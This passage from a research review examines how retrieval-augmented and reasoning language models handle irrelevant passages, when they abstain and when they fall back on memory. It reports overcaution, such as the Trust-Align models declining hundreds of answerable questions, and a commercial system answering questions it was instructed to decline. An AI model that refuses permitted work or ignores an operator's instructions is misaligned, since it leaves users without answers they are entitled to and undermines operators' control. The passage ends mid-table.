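The second analysis avoids much of this problem. The researchers generated five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. With no added text, longer answers were less accurate on some datasets and more accurate on others, including Musique. With hard negatives, they were less accurate for every dataset and model in the analysis.

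Even so, the model determined how long each attempt ran, so an attempt may be long because it had already gone wrong, as in the Fort Davis example. Cutting it short would not necessarily yield the right answer. To test whether length itself does harm, researchers would need to control it, for instance by assigning random limits on the number of reasoning tokens.

The paper's study of attention, which determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next step of the computation, has a similar limit. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved simple arithmetic problems that contained irrelevant statistics, its attention to the statistics was higher in the problems it got wrong. The extra attention could have caused the errors, or it could be a sign that the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

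### How an unrelated sentence weakens a remembered answer

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for causes by changing parts of the model's computation and measuring the effect. In their running example, they put different text before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded how the model's logit for "Berlin" changed. A logit is the score that the model converts into a probability.

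| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

In this example, a sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a false statement about Germany. The sentence about France helped even though it doesn't contain the answer, probably because it showed the model what kind of word to supply.

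Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect through several steps:

1. Some layers of the model attach related information to each word. The information attached to "Germany" survived when they added the irrelevant sentence, but the model attached information to "Computers" too.
2. Attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copied words from the irrelevant sentence to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
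3. Heads that look for a suitable answer mostly ignored the irrelevant sentence.
4. A small group, which the researchers call intrusion heads, shifted part of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. Their output then promoted words such as "Computers" and gave less support to "Berlin".

The loss of support for "Berlin" came mainly from the weaker contribution of the question. The sentence about computers did not directly argue against "Berlin". A head's attention adds up to one, so whatever it spends on the sentence is unavailable for the question. If *P* is the part of a head's output that comes from the irrelevant text, *U* the part from everything else, and *a* the share of attention on the irrelevant text, then blocking access to that text changes the output from

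$$P + U \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{U}{1-a}$$

provided that the head's inputs stay the same. For a head that spends 40% of its attention on the irrelevant text, the block removes *P* and multiplies the rest by about 1.67.

Blocking about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, recovered on average 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction across four tasks. On one of these tasks, HotpotQA with irrelevant passages added to the supporting ones, it recovered 48.5%. Blocking these heads largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also read useful evidence, recovered only 30.5%.

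The researchers also replaced the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, so nearly all the damage passes through that one position. The method needs a clean copy of the prompt, which a deployed RAG system does not have.

The experiments on Germany and similar facts test recall directly, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. They show that irrelevant text can weaken recall while the stored knowledge stays intact. However, they covered only base models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and no reasoning models. Weaker recall also probably explains little of the large drop in answers from instruction-tuned models. After a random document, the base version of Gemma 3 27B still answered most of the questions it could answer without one, while the instruction-tuned version almost always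 abstained. That difference looks more like learned abstention than a failure of recall.

### Detecting irrelevance without resisting it

An irrelevant passage may lower a model's accuracy even when the model detects that the passage is useless. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave six chat models trivia questions with correct, false or irrelevant passages. Each irrelevant passage was the correct one for a different question. These passages lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 70.8% without a passage to 57.9%, and that of Qwen 2.5 3B from 43.5% to 29.3%. Gemma 2 9B lost only about two percentage points.

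Liu and colleagues then asked four of the models to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that they could answer each question, without answering it. Llama 3 8B gave a higher rating with the correct passage than with the irrelevant one for 93.6% of questions, and the average across the four models was 78.6%. The models therefore often rated the correct passage higher, even though the irrelevant one still lowered their accuracy.

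The researchers also built a measure from the models' internal activity:

$$\Psi = \mathrm{ECS} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{PKS}$$

The external context score (ECS) measures how closely the model's internal state while answering resembles the parts of the passage it attended to most. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the layers often associated with stored knowledge change the prediction. A factor λ puts the two scores on the same scale. The measure that combines them was higher for the correct passage than for the irrelevant one on 84.3% of questions.

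The internal result is weaker evidence than the confidence ratings that the model detects irrelevant passages. A model that answers from a correct passage will produce a state that resembles that passage, so a higher Ψ may show only that the model used it, not that it judged the other passage irrelevant. Both tests also compare two separate runs, whereas a RAG system has to judge the passages it receives without a correct one for comparison.

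The models' confidence ratings were also a poor way to spot false passages. They were higher with a correct passage than with a false one on only 21.4% of questions, compared with 79.2% for Ψ.

Liu and colleagues suspect that models learn to rely on whatever passages they receive because they rarely see irrelevant ones in training, but did not test this explanation or any reasoning models. Reasoning could give a model a chance to act when it detects an irrelevant passage, as when Qwen3 wrote that a passage "doesn't mention" the answer and then used its own knowledge. But in the Fort Davis trace, the model repeatedly wrote "Not relevant" and still gave a wrong answer.

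### Losing track of the documents while reasoning

The reasoning trace adds text to the input, which may make the supplied documents harder to use. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *RecaLLM* with a long list of keys and random values. In one task, the prompt named a key and the model had to copy its value. In the other, the model first had to solve a math problem to find the key. The models usually solved the problem but often failed to copy the right value.

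To give the models extra help, the researchers then took attempts that had found the correct key, cut them off where the lookup began, and supplied the key and the exact start of its entry. The table gives accuracy for lists of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Key given in the prompt | Key found by solving a problem | Start of the entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
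| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 61.1% | 32.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 82.2% | 47.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly calculated the key 2880 but invented the value. It produced the same wrong value when the researchers supplied the start of the row. Whitecross and Rahimi conclude that the main problem is copying and suggest that the text of the trace is a distraction. Copying can't explain every failure, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B attempted the lookup in only 41% of the cases where it had solved the problem.

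This is the only one of the four proposed mechanisms with a direct comparison of thinking on and off, and thinking reduced the drop in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 42% relative to direct lookup with thinking off and by 27% with it on. The drop was smaller partly because thinking lowered the direct-lookup baseline, but accuracy after the mathematics problem was also about six points higher with thinking on. For lists of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, the drop was 80% with thinking off and 60% with it on.

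Random values make the task unusually hard because a model can't infer them from context or recall them from training. In a real RAG system, a similar failure could be mistaken for memory fallback. The system might retrieve the right passage, but the model could read it, reason at length, fail to find the detail again and supply one from memory.

To reduce such errors, Whitecross and Rahimi trained models to write marked quotations during their reasoning. The software restricts each quotation to an exact copy of earlier text. Reinforcement learning rewards both a correct final answer and quoting the right evidence. Across lists of all lengths, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 92.8% when it had to solve a problem to find the key. A version trained without the exact-copy rule scored 72.1%, so the rule helped with random values. But on ordinary questions that required several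 facts, the version without the rule scored higher, at 70.2% against 62.2%.

### Giving up a correct answer after using a tool

Outside evidence can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models difficult questions and access to Python and Wikipedia. One multiple-choice question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Two of the options were equivalent, and the correct choice was a third option that combined them. Before using a tool, a model gave the combined option a probability of 99%. Python then returned the correct number, 98,770, and the model switched to the option that contained only that number.

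The researchers describe such changes with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the correct answer before it uses the tool, *q* the support that the tool result provides, and *r* the probability afterwards. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(r) = (1-\lambda)\operatorname{logit}(p) + \lambda \operatorname{logit}(q)$$

where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and *λ* is the weight that the model gives the tool, from 0 to 1. Suppose a model starts at 90% and a tool result provides only 50% support. If the two have equal weight, the model ends at 75%. When the model's initial support is stronger than the tool's expected support, the best weight is zero, which means ignoring the result.

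For Qwen3-Coder-30B, tool use raised the average probability of the correct answer by 17 points. But when the model's initial belief was stronger than the estimated support from the tool, 15.2% of the updates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% in the other cases.

That contrast exaggerates the effect, because many of the other cases began with a wrong answer and so could not lose a correct one. To estimate the effect of chance, Zhao, Liu and colleagues shuffled the updates among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. In cases with strong initial beliefs, the shuffled updates lowered the probability of the correct answer from above 50% to below it 10.2% of the time. The actual updates did so 15.3% of the time, about five percentage points more.

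People then reviewed 240 wrong answers that the models had given after using tools. In 34.6% of them, the model treated the tool result as support for its answer even though the result contradicted it. In another 24.6%, the model treated irrelevant evidence as support. Confidence was little help in finding these errors. In a separate review by GPT-5, 98.2% of the wrong answers with contradictory or irrelevant evidence had a probability of at least 80%.

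The way a prompt presents a misleading clue also affects how often models accept it. The researchers added the same clue under different framings to questions that the models had answered correctly with high confidence. The models switched to a wrong answer 49.8% of the time on average when the clue appeared as a tool result, and 69.2% when it was presented as a reflection. Adding an instruction that limited the authority of the tool result reduced the rate to 19.1%. These clues were misleading rather than irrelevant and came from cases where tools had already caused errors, so the rates do not apply to ordinary retrieval.

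The experiments compared answers with and without tools, so they do not isolate any effect of reasoning training. The initial answers depended on calculation and inference as well as memory. The results still suggest that RAG systems could check their answers by answering each question both with and without outside evidence. When the two answers differed, choosing the one with the more concentrated probabilities made overall accuracy 1.8 to 5.2 points higher than an existing method that weights answers by confidence.

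## Answering from memory or admitting that the answer is missing

Sometimes neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer. Suppose the shopper asks how long refunds take under a scheme the retailer launched yesterday. The collection has no page about the scheme, and the model finished training months ago, so the assistant should say that it doesn't have this information.

The fallback rate doesn't cover this case, because it counts only questions that the model can answer from memory. Researchers also need to measure how often a model abstains when it has no way of knowing the answer. Raising one rate tends to lower the other, because a model that becomes more willing to answer in general will use more of what it knows but also invent more answers when it doesn't know. To improve both rates, a model has to get better at recognizing which questions it can answer from memory.

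### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models without retrieval on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. Others rest on a false premise, ask about a matter of opinion or concern events after the model's training. A reply counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

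The researchers compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. They paired DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps most. They often made up the missing detail and calculated an answer from it. Their reasoning traces contained more doubt than their final answers. When the researchers increased s1.1's reasoning from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention rate stayed level or fell.

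Both reasoning models learned by imitating traces from other models, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides better evidence because its developers released a version from each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, the sharpest drop came much earlier, when the developers trained the model on example replies.

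In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested seven reasoning models from six families, and six of the models had an instruction-tuned counterpart. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench and half from a set of school mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop and abstain as soon as they noticed a gap.

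The reasoning models were better at answering than at abstaining, while the instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining. The researchers conclude that reasoning training harms abstention, but their test compares the gap between answering and abstaining. That gap would also widen if reasoning training improved the answers and left abstention unchanged, so the result supports the AbstentionBench finding less firmly than it first appears to.

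The traces show that the models often noticed the missing information but kept reasoning despite the instruction to stop. On the unanswerable questions, they needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify what was missing. Four of the models averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained models with a reward for stopping sooner, which a later section covers.

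These studies, which did not use retrieval, suggest that reasoning training makes models more willing to answer. But when DeepSeek-R1 and V3 were given unhelpful passages and a strict prompt, as described earlier, they refused equally often.

### Questions newer than the documents

*DeclineCraft*, the Minecraft benchmark mentioned in earlier sections, tests abstention when both sources lack the answer. Thakur and colleagues took the game's wiki as it stood on March 31, 2025 and used its 2,642 pages as the document collection. They wrote 700 answerable questions from those pages and 300 unanswerable ones from 170 pages that contributors created later. Both kinds of question went through the same steps:

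1. A language model reads three random passages from the old pages and writes a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains.
2. Software picks a passage related to the scenario, from the old pages for an answerable question and from the new pages for an unanswerable one.
3. The language model chooses a fact from that passage and writes a question about it, which follows the scenario.
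4. A different model checks whether the old pages contain the answer.

The researchers then reviewed every unanswerable question by hand and replaced 21 malformed ones. The scenarios make the test harder because they lead the retriever to familiar topics. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, it returned at least one of the passages that the scenario came from. When the researchers removed the scenarios, the average rate at which ten models correctly abstained rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

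A newer model might have learned the later facts in training, so the researchers also asked the unanswerable questions without documents. gpt-oss-120b scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed. Its correct answers must have been guesses based on older rules of the game, such as assuming that a new copper tool works like the iron one. Because the other models scored no higher, there was no sign that any had learned the new facts. The benchmark still counts such correct guesses as failures to abstain, which is a strict standard.

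The first section described an abstention and a premise denial in response to the question about copper horse armor. Llama 3.3 70B also invented an answer to this question when it had no documents, giving 8 armor points instead of 4, but abstained when it had documents.

### More retrieval and less abstention

The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them with thinking both on and off, which gave 40 configurations. Each configuration answered every question without retrieval, with one round of retrieval (five passages), and with iterative retrieval, in which the model could ask for up to two more rounds if it judged the passages insufficient. The table gives averages across the 40 configurations.

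| | No retrieval | One round | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions: abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable questions: denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable questions: answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable questions: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable questions: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval made models abstain more often when the answer was missing and attempt more questions when it was available, so they had not simply become more cautious. The rise in abstention was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. This resembles the suppression of memory that Cheng and colleagues found with irrelevant documents, except that here the models' memory contained nothing useful.

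Part of the rise may come from the prompt used with retrieval, which told models to refuse if "the provided context or your own knowledge" did not contain the answer. This wording could lead a model to refuse whenever the passages lacked the answer, even if it could have answered from memory. Most models evidently didn't apply it that strictly, since they attempted 97.3% of the answerable questions although the retriever had found the right passage for only 91.0%.

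Iterative retrieval then undid part of the gain. Abstention fell significantly in 30 configurations and rose significantly in none, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. For example, one question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. Without documents, gpt-oss-120b invented three types. After one round of retrieval, it correctly abstained. After further rounds, it found a page about the Magma Cube, treated the two creatures as the same and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes instead of the Sulfur Cube's twelve types.

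Extra text may be enough to cause some of this. Among 11 models, abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten and 44.9% with iterative retrieval. Abstention also fell when the search improved. Across 12 models, it averaged 54.7% with the standard retriever and 49.8% with query rewriting and reranking added, although few of the changes in individual models were statistically significant. Amiraz and colleagues' finding about hard negatives may explain this, since better search brings in passages that look more relevant even when they don't contain the answer.

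Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to abstention. With one round of retrieval, the share of unanswerable questions on which models abstained ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off. Gemini's high rate came partly from general caution, because it attempted only 78.7% of answerable questions. When asked which mob frightens cave spiders, it said the documents did not contain the answer, although the correct answer, armadillos, was in the top passage. Gemma 4 31B, also with thinking off, had a better balance, abstaining on 83.3% of unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of answerable ones.

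### What thinking changes

Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average. The drop was significant for 8 of the 13 switchable models, and no model improved significantly. With one round of retrieval, the average change was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Model families differed widely despite that small average. With retrieval, thinking raised abstention by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by 11.6 points in the other seven. In Qwen3 30B-A3B, the direction of the effect depended on whether the model had documents. Thinking lowered abstention from 49.0% to 11.4% without them, but raised it from 44.7% to 60.5% with them. In Gemma 4 31B, thinking lowered abstention with documents from 83.3% to 65.0%.

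Thakur and colleagues also compared each model's replies to the same unanswerable question with thinking off and on. The table shows the total changes across the 13 models.

| Change when thinking was turned on | No retrieval (3,404 pairs of replies) | One round (3,584 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention became premise denial | 372 | 315 |
| Premise denial became abstention | 51 | 133 |
| Abstention became an answer | 309 | 156 |
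| An answer became abstention | 132 | 355 |

Without documents, thinking mostly replaced abstentions with denials and invented answers. Thinking still produced more denials when documents were provided, but it also prevented more unsupported answers than it introduced. A reasoning trace may help a model detect that the passages lack the answer, as the first section suggested. Qwen3 models account for 283 of those 355 changes from an answer to an abstention, so this benefit may be largely limited to that family.

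The Qwen3.5 results are less reliable than the others. The researchers excluded any question on which a model used up its 16,000 tokens without giving a final answer. Without retrieval, only 129 of the 300 questions remained for comparing Qwen3.5 35B-A3B with thinking off and on.

### Whether a premise denial counts as abstention

The finding that thinking lowers abstention without retrieval depends on how the researchers classify premise denials, where a model asserts that the thing it was asked about does not exist. Their main measure counts these denials as failures. If they count as abstentions instead, turning thinking on raises the average abstention rate by 1.9 points, with five models improving significantly and three getting significantly worse. So without documents, thinking mainly changed how models declined to answer, from admitting uncertainty to denying the premise.

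The main findings on retrieval hold under either rule. When denials count as abstentions, one round of retrieval still raises the abstention rate significantly in 32 configurations, and iterative retrieval still lowers it in 22. But comparisons between models can change greatly. With one round of retrieval, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1% when denials were not counted. When denials are counted, the rates are 72.0% and 73.9%.

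The strict rule makes sense because the armor exists, and a player who is told otherwise has received false information. But the benchmark contains only questions about real things, since the researchers removed those about made-up items. A model that always replied "this may be newer than my information" would score perfectly on the unanswerable questions, even if it would say the same about an invented item. AbstentionBench does include questions with false premises, which a model should point out. A useful assistant needs both to admit when its information may be out of date and to point out false premises, and neither benchmark alone tests whether it can tell the two situations apart.

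People also find it hard to distinguish abstention from denial. Three students labeled 70 replies, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.57. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the two categories. The hardest replies to label first admitted that the documents lacked the answer, then denied that the thing existed. The automatic judge matched the majority label on 96% of replies. Telling models that the game might contain newer items could reduce denials, but the researchers didn't test this.

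### Models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues tested three models fine-tuned to abstain, with one round of retrieval. All three started from Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models. Trust-Align learned to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and state what was missing.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Attempted answerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
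|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |

The approximate figures follow from the models' overall accuracy and their accuracy on the questions they attempted.

Fine-tuning made the models abstain far more often, but they also declined many questions that they could have answered. Trust-Align 3B abstained on 395 of the 700 answerable questions, while the model it was fine-tuned from had scored 43.2% on those same questions. Missing passages explain few of these refusals, because the retriever failed to find the right passage for only about 63 of the 700 questions. Trust-Align must therefore have declined at least 330 or so questions even though the retriever had found the right passage.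 On the questions it attempted, it was about as accurate as before fine-tuning.

Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy, but much of its gain came from its prompt. With the same prompt template, the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. None of the three models clearly beat the best trade-off that other models had achieved. The test also differs from their training, since it lets models answer from memory and Abstain-R1 had no retrieved documents in training.

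### Refusing questions that the model could have answered

Unhelpful documents can cause needless refusals even without special training. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues first identified the questions that a model could answer reliably without documents, then asked it the same questions with ten passages. They call the unhelpful passages irrelevant, but chose ones that closely matched the question in wording and meaning, so most were probably hard negatives. For example, they paired a question about the end date of the 2022 Winter Olympics with a passage about a bobsled event that debuted there.

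The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B on the questions it should have answered from a Chinese-language test.

| Documents supplied | Refused | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 21.7% | 78.3% |
| Ten unhelpful passages | 35.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| One supporting and nine unhelpful passages | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

The paper focuses mainly on the rise in refusals, but wrong answers rose by almost as much. Together, these increases left a fallback rate of at most about 19% (14.5 divided by 78.3). Adding a single supporting passage eliminated refusals, so the model could evidently recognize useful evidence among nine distracting passages. When it failed, it either treated a lack of evidence in the passages as a lack of knowledge or answered from passages that did not help.

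Training a model to refuse can make this worse or better, depending on the examples. One method used examples without documents to train the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong. The model then refused 67.8% of the questions whose answers it knew when given ten unhelpful passages. Zhou and colleagues instead put unhelpful passages in the training examples and taught the model to answer anyway if it knew the fact. Refusals fell to 27.0% and wrong answers to 15.8%.

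The study did not include reasoning models. The closest comparison is the EchoQA result for o1-preview, which rarely chose "unknown" for facts it knew. Being more willing to answer helps when a model knows the fact, but hurts on *DeclineCraft* questions, which can't be answered from memory.

### How often newer models guess

Most of the models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes results for newer models on AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 expert-level questions that models answer without documents. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer.

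A model with more knowledge can still guess. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly on this test than its peers, but it also gave wrong answers more often and responded that it didn't know less often.

A low rate does not necessarily mean few wrong answers overall. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest is wrong on 20% of all questions, the same share as a model that answers only 20% correctly and guesses wrong on a quarter of the rest. A low rate also does not require much knowledge. The lowest rate on one of the firm's lists, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with a billion parameters and no reasoning. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index that rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize refusals.

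These rates do not measure how models behave with documents, which *DeclineCraft* shows can be very different. Command A abstained on 2.0% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and on 69.7% with one round of retrieval, while Qwen3 30B-A3B, with thinking off, went from 49.0% to 44.7%. A model that often guesses without documents may therefore be one of the more careful ones in a RAG system.

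## Effects on the reliability of retrieval systems

When retrieval fails and a model answers from memory, the effect on the RAG system's reliability depends mainly on how often that memory is right. Answering from memory usually helps with stable, widely published facts, such as the EU withdrawal period, but is likely to mislead users about a company's own refund terms or a recently changed rule.

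In regulated work, a correct answer from a model's memory can still be inadequate. If a bank's staff must be able to show which approved document supports their advice, an answer without a source doesn't meet that requirement.

### An example with 1,000 queries

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a system receives 1,000 queries, and retrieval does not help with 200 of them. One model tries to answer 90% of those 200 from memory, and another tries to answer 30%. Answers from memory are correct 70% of the time for public facts and 5% of the time for private ones.

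| Share attempted | Subject | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Public facts | 126 | 54 | 20 |
| 90% | Private facts | 9 | 171 | 20 |
| 30% | Public facts | 42 | 18 | 140 |
| 30% | Private facts | 3 | 57 | 140 |

The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to attempt a question whether or not its memory is right. A model that attempts questions more often when its memory is right would do better. On public facts, its memory is right for 140 of the 200 questions, so all 60 of its attempts could be right. On private facts, its memory is right for only 10, so at least 50 of the 60 attempts would be wrong.

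Which model scores higher also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the 90% model has the higher net score on public facts, 72 against 24. If a wrong answer loses four times as many, both net scores are negative and the 90% model's is lower, at −90 against −30.

### Why accuracy scores hide the problem

Suppose both models also answer the other 800 queries, 760 of them correctly. On public facts, overall accuracy is then 88.6% for the 90% model and 80.2% for the 30% model. The 88.6% includes 126 correct answers that came from the model's memory, not the documents. Retrieval helped with only 800 of the 1,000 queries, but an operator who sees the overall figure could conclude that it works almost nine times in ten.

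On private facts, the two models have similar accuracy (76.9% and 76.3%), but the first gives 211 wrong answers and the second gives 97. Accuracy doesn't show this difference because abstentions and wrong answers count the same.

### Questions whose answers are missing from the collection

An operator can detect when a system falls back on its internal knowledge by asking questions that the collection cannot answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports such a test of three commercial systems, run in August 2026. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems tested. They published their logs so that others can check the results.

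They took 1,000 short factual questions, collected one web document for each, and uploaded the same documents to every system. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions as "canaries", which a system should decline to answer because nothing in its collection supports an answer. Each system received every question three times, which gave 54 canary trials per system.

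| System | Model | Canaries answered | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when it answered | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 98.1% | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% |

Google's system had the highest accuracy and answered 53 of the 54 canary trials, all of which it had been instructed to decline. It was right in 33 of them, and those count as successes under ordinary accuracy. If it had declined all 54, its accuracy would have fallen from 96.8% to 95.7%.

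Do Rosario and colleagues also used a score that gives one point for a right answer, subtracts four for a wrong one and gives nothing for declining. Any answer to a canary lost four points, even a correct one. OpenAI's system came first with an average of 0.862. Google's averaged 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, and the difference between those two could be due to chance. CustomGPT.ai's system was cautious with canaries, but it also declined many questions that its documents could answer, which kept it from coming out ahead.

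Eighteen canaries are too few to tell whether OpenAI's system performed differently from CustomGPT.ai's, but the difference between those two and Google's is far too large to be chance. The researchers told the OpenAI and Google systems to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but a technical limit kept them from giving CustomGPT.ai's the same instruction. Google's system answered the canaries despite the instruction. Some of its correct answers may have drawn on clues in related documents as well as on memory.

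The researchers turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in every system, so the study does not compare reasoning models with others. It does show that a system can answer nearly every unsupported question with very little reasoning.

Readers could not reliably identify wrong answers by checking whether they had citations. Outside the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's system gave 64 wrong answers and Google's gave 70, and at least 98% of each system's wrong answers came with retrieved sources.

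### Systems that search repeatedly

Letting a model search again helps if the answer exists, but if it doesn't, each extra search raises the chance of finding something that only resembles one. In *DeclineCraft*, extra rounds of retrieval made models less likely to abstain when they should. Agents that use tools are also vulnerable to irrelevant text, which made one small model's performance collapse on NoisyBench's simulated customer-service task.

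*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath et al., 2026) tested nine models on nearly 1,200 questions. Half were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, or it leaves out a necessary detail. When the models could search Wikipedia up to ten times, their average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the rate at which they abstained on the unanswerable ones fell from about 54% to 48%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounted for more than half of that fall. The other eight models' abstention rates fell by an average of 2.5 points.

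The researchers use "over-searching" for searches that add cost without improving the result. They measure the cost in tokens per correct response:

$$\mathrm{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\sum_q c_q}$$

For each question *q*, *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The value of *c* is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly abstains, and 0 otherwise. The weights reflect typical prices.

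In an experiment that raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, the model's accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. Its abstention rate fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, and the number of tokens it used per correct response rose from 722 to more than 9,000. These token counts call for some caution because o4-mini used only about 1,020 tokens per correct response in the main experiment, with a limit of ten searches, but about 7,500 in this one with a limit of nine.

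Xie and colleagues conclude that over-searching is worse in reasoning models. Their closest comparisons, all with search available, show only small differences in abstention.

| Model or setting | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, instruction-tuned | 72.1% | 52.5% | 812 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 72.8% | 51.2% | 1,292 |
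| o4-mini, low effort | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

With about 600 unanswerable questions, gaps of 1.2 or 1.3 points could easily be due to chance. Token use is clearly higher, but a reasoning trace uses tokens even if the model does not search more.

A more direct analysis also gives little sign that reasoning affects unnecessary searching. For each correct response, the researchers worked out the smallest number of searches that would have produced it. On average, six models searched 70.5% more than necessary, or 0.62 times per question when 0.36 would have been enough. The only reasoning model among them, o4-mini, was slightly below that average, at 63.6%.

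Abstention varied much more with what the searches returned. Models abstained 89–99% of the time when every relevant document suggested that the question had no answer, for instance by correcting a false premise, but only 16–20% when every relevant document seemed to support an answer. The questions in the two groups differed, which may explain part of the gap. Only 13–22% of the documents returned for these questions suggested that the question had no answer. People mostly write about what they know, so a search for something unknown tends to return pages about something else.

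### Whether search-trained models use what they find

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train models to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading results. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right, so a model can be rewarded without using the text it retrieves.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked three links in this process: whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last reasoning step. The second link is the most relevant to when models fall back on memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged this link and marked a reasoning step as unfaithful if it ignored or contradicted the retrieved text or made unsupported claims.

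The table gives results for four models with 7 billion parameters on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA.

| Model | Exactly correct answers: NQ | HotpotQA | Reasoning faithful to results: NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
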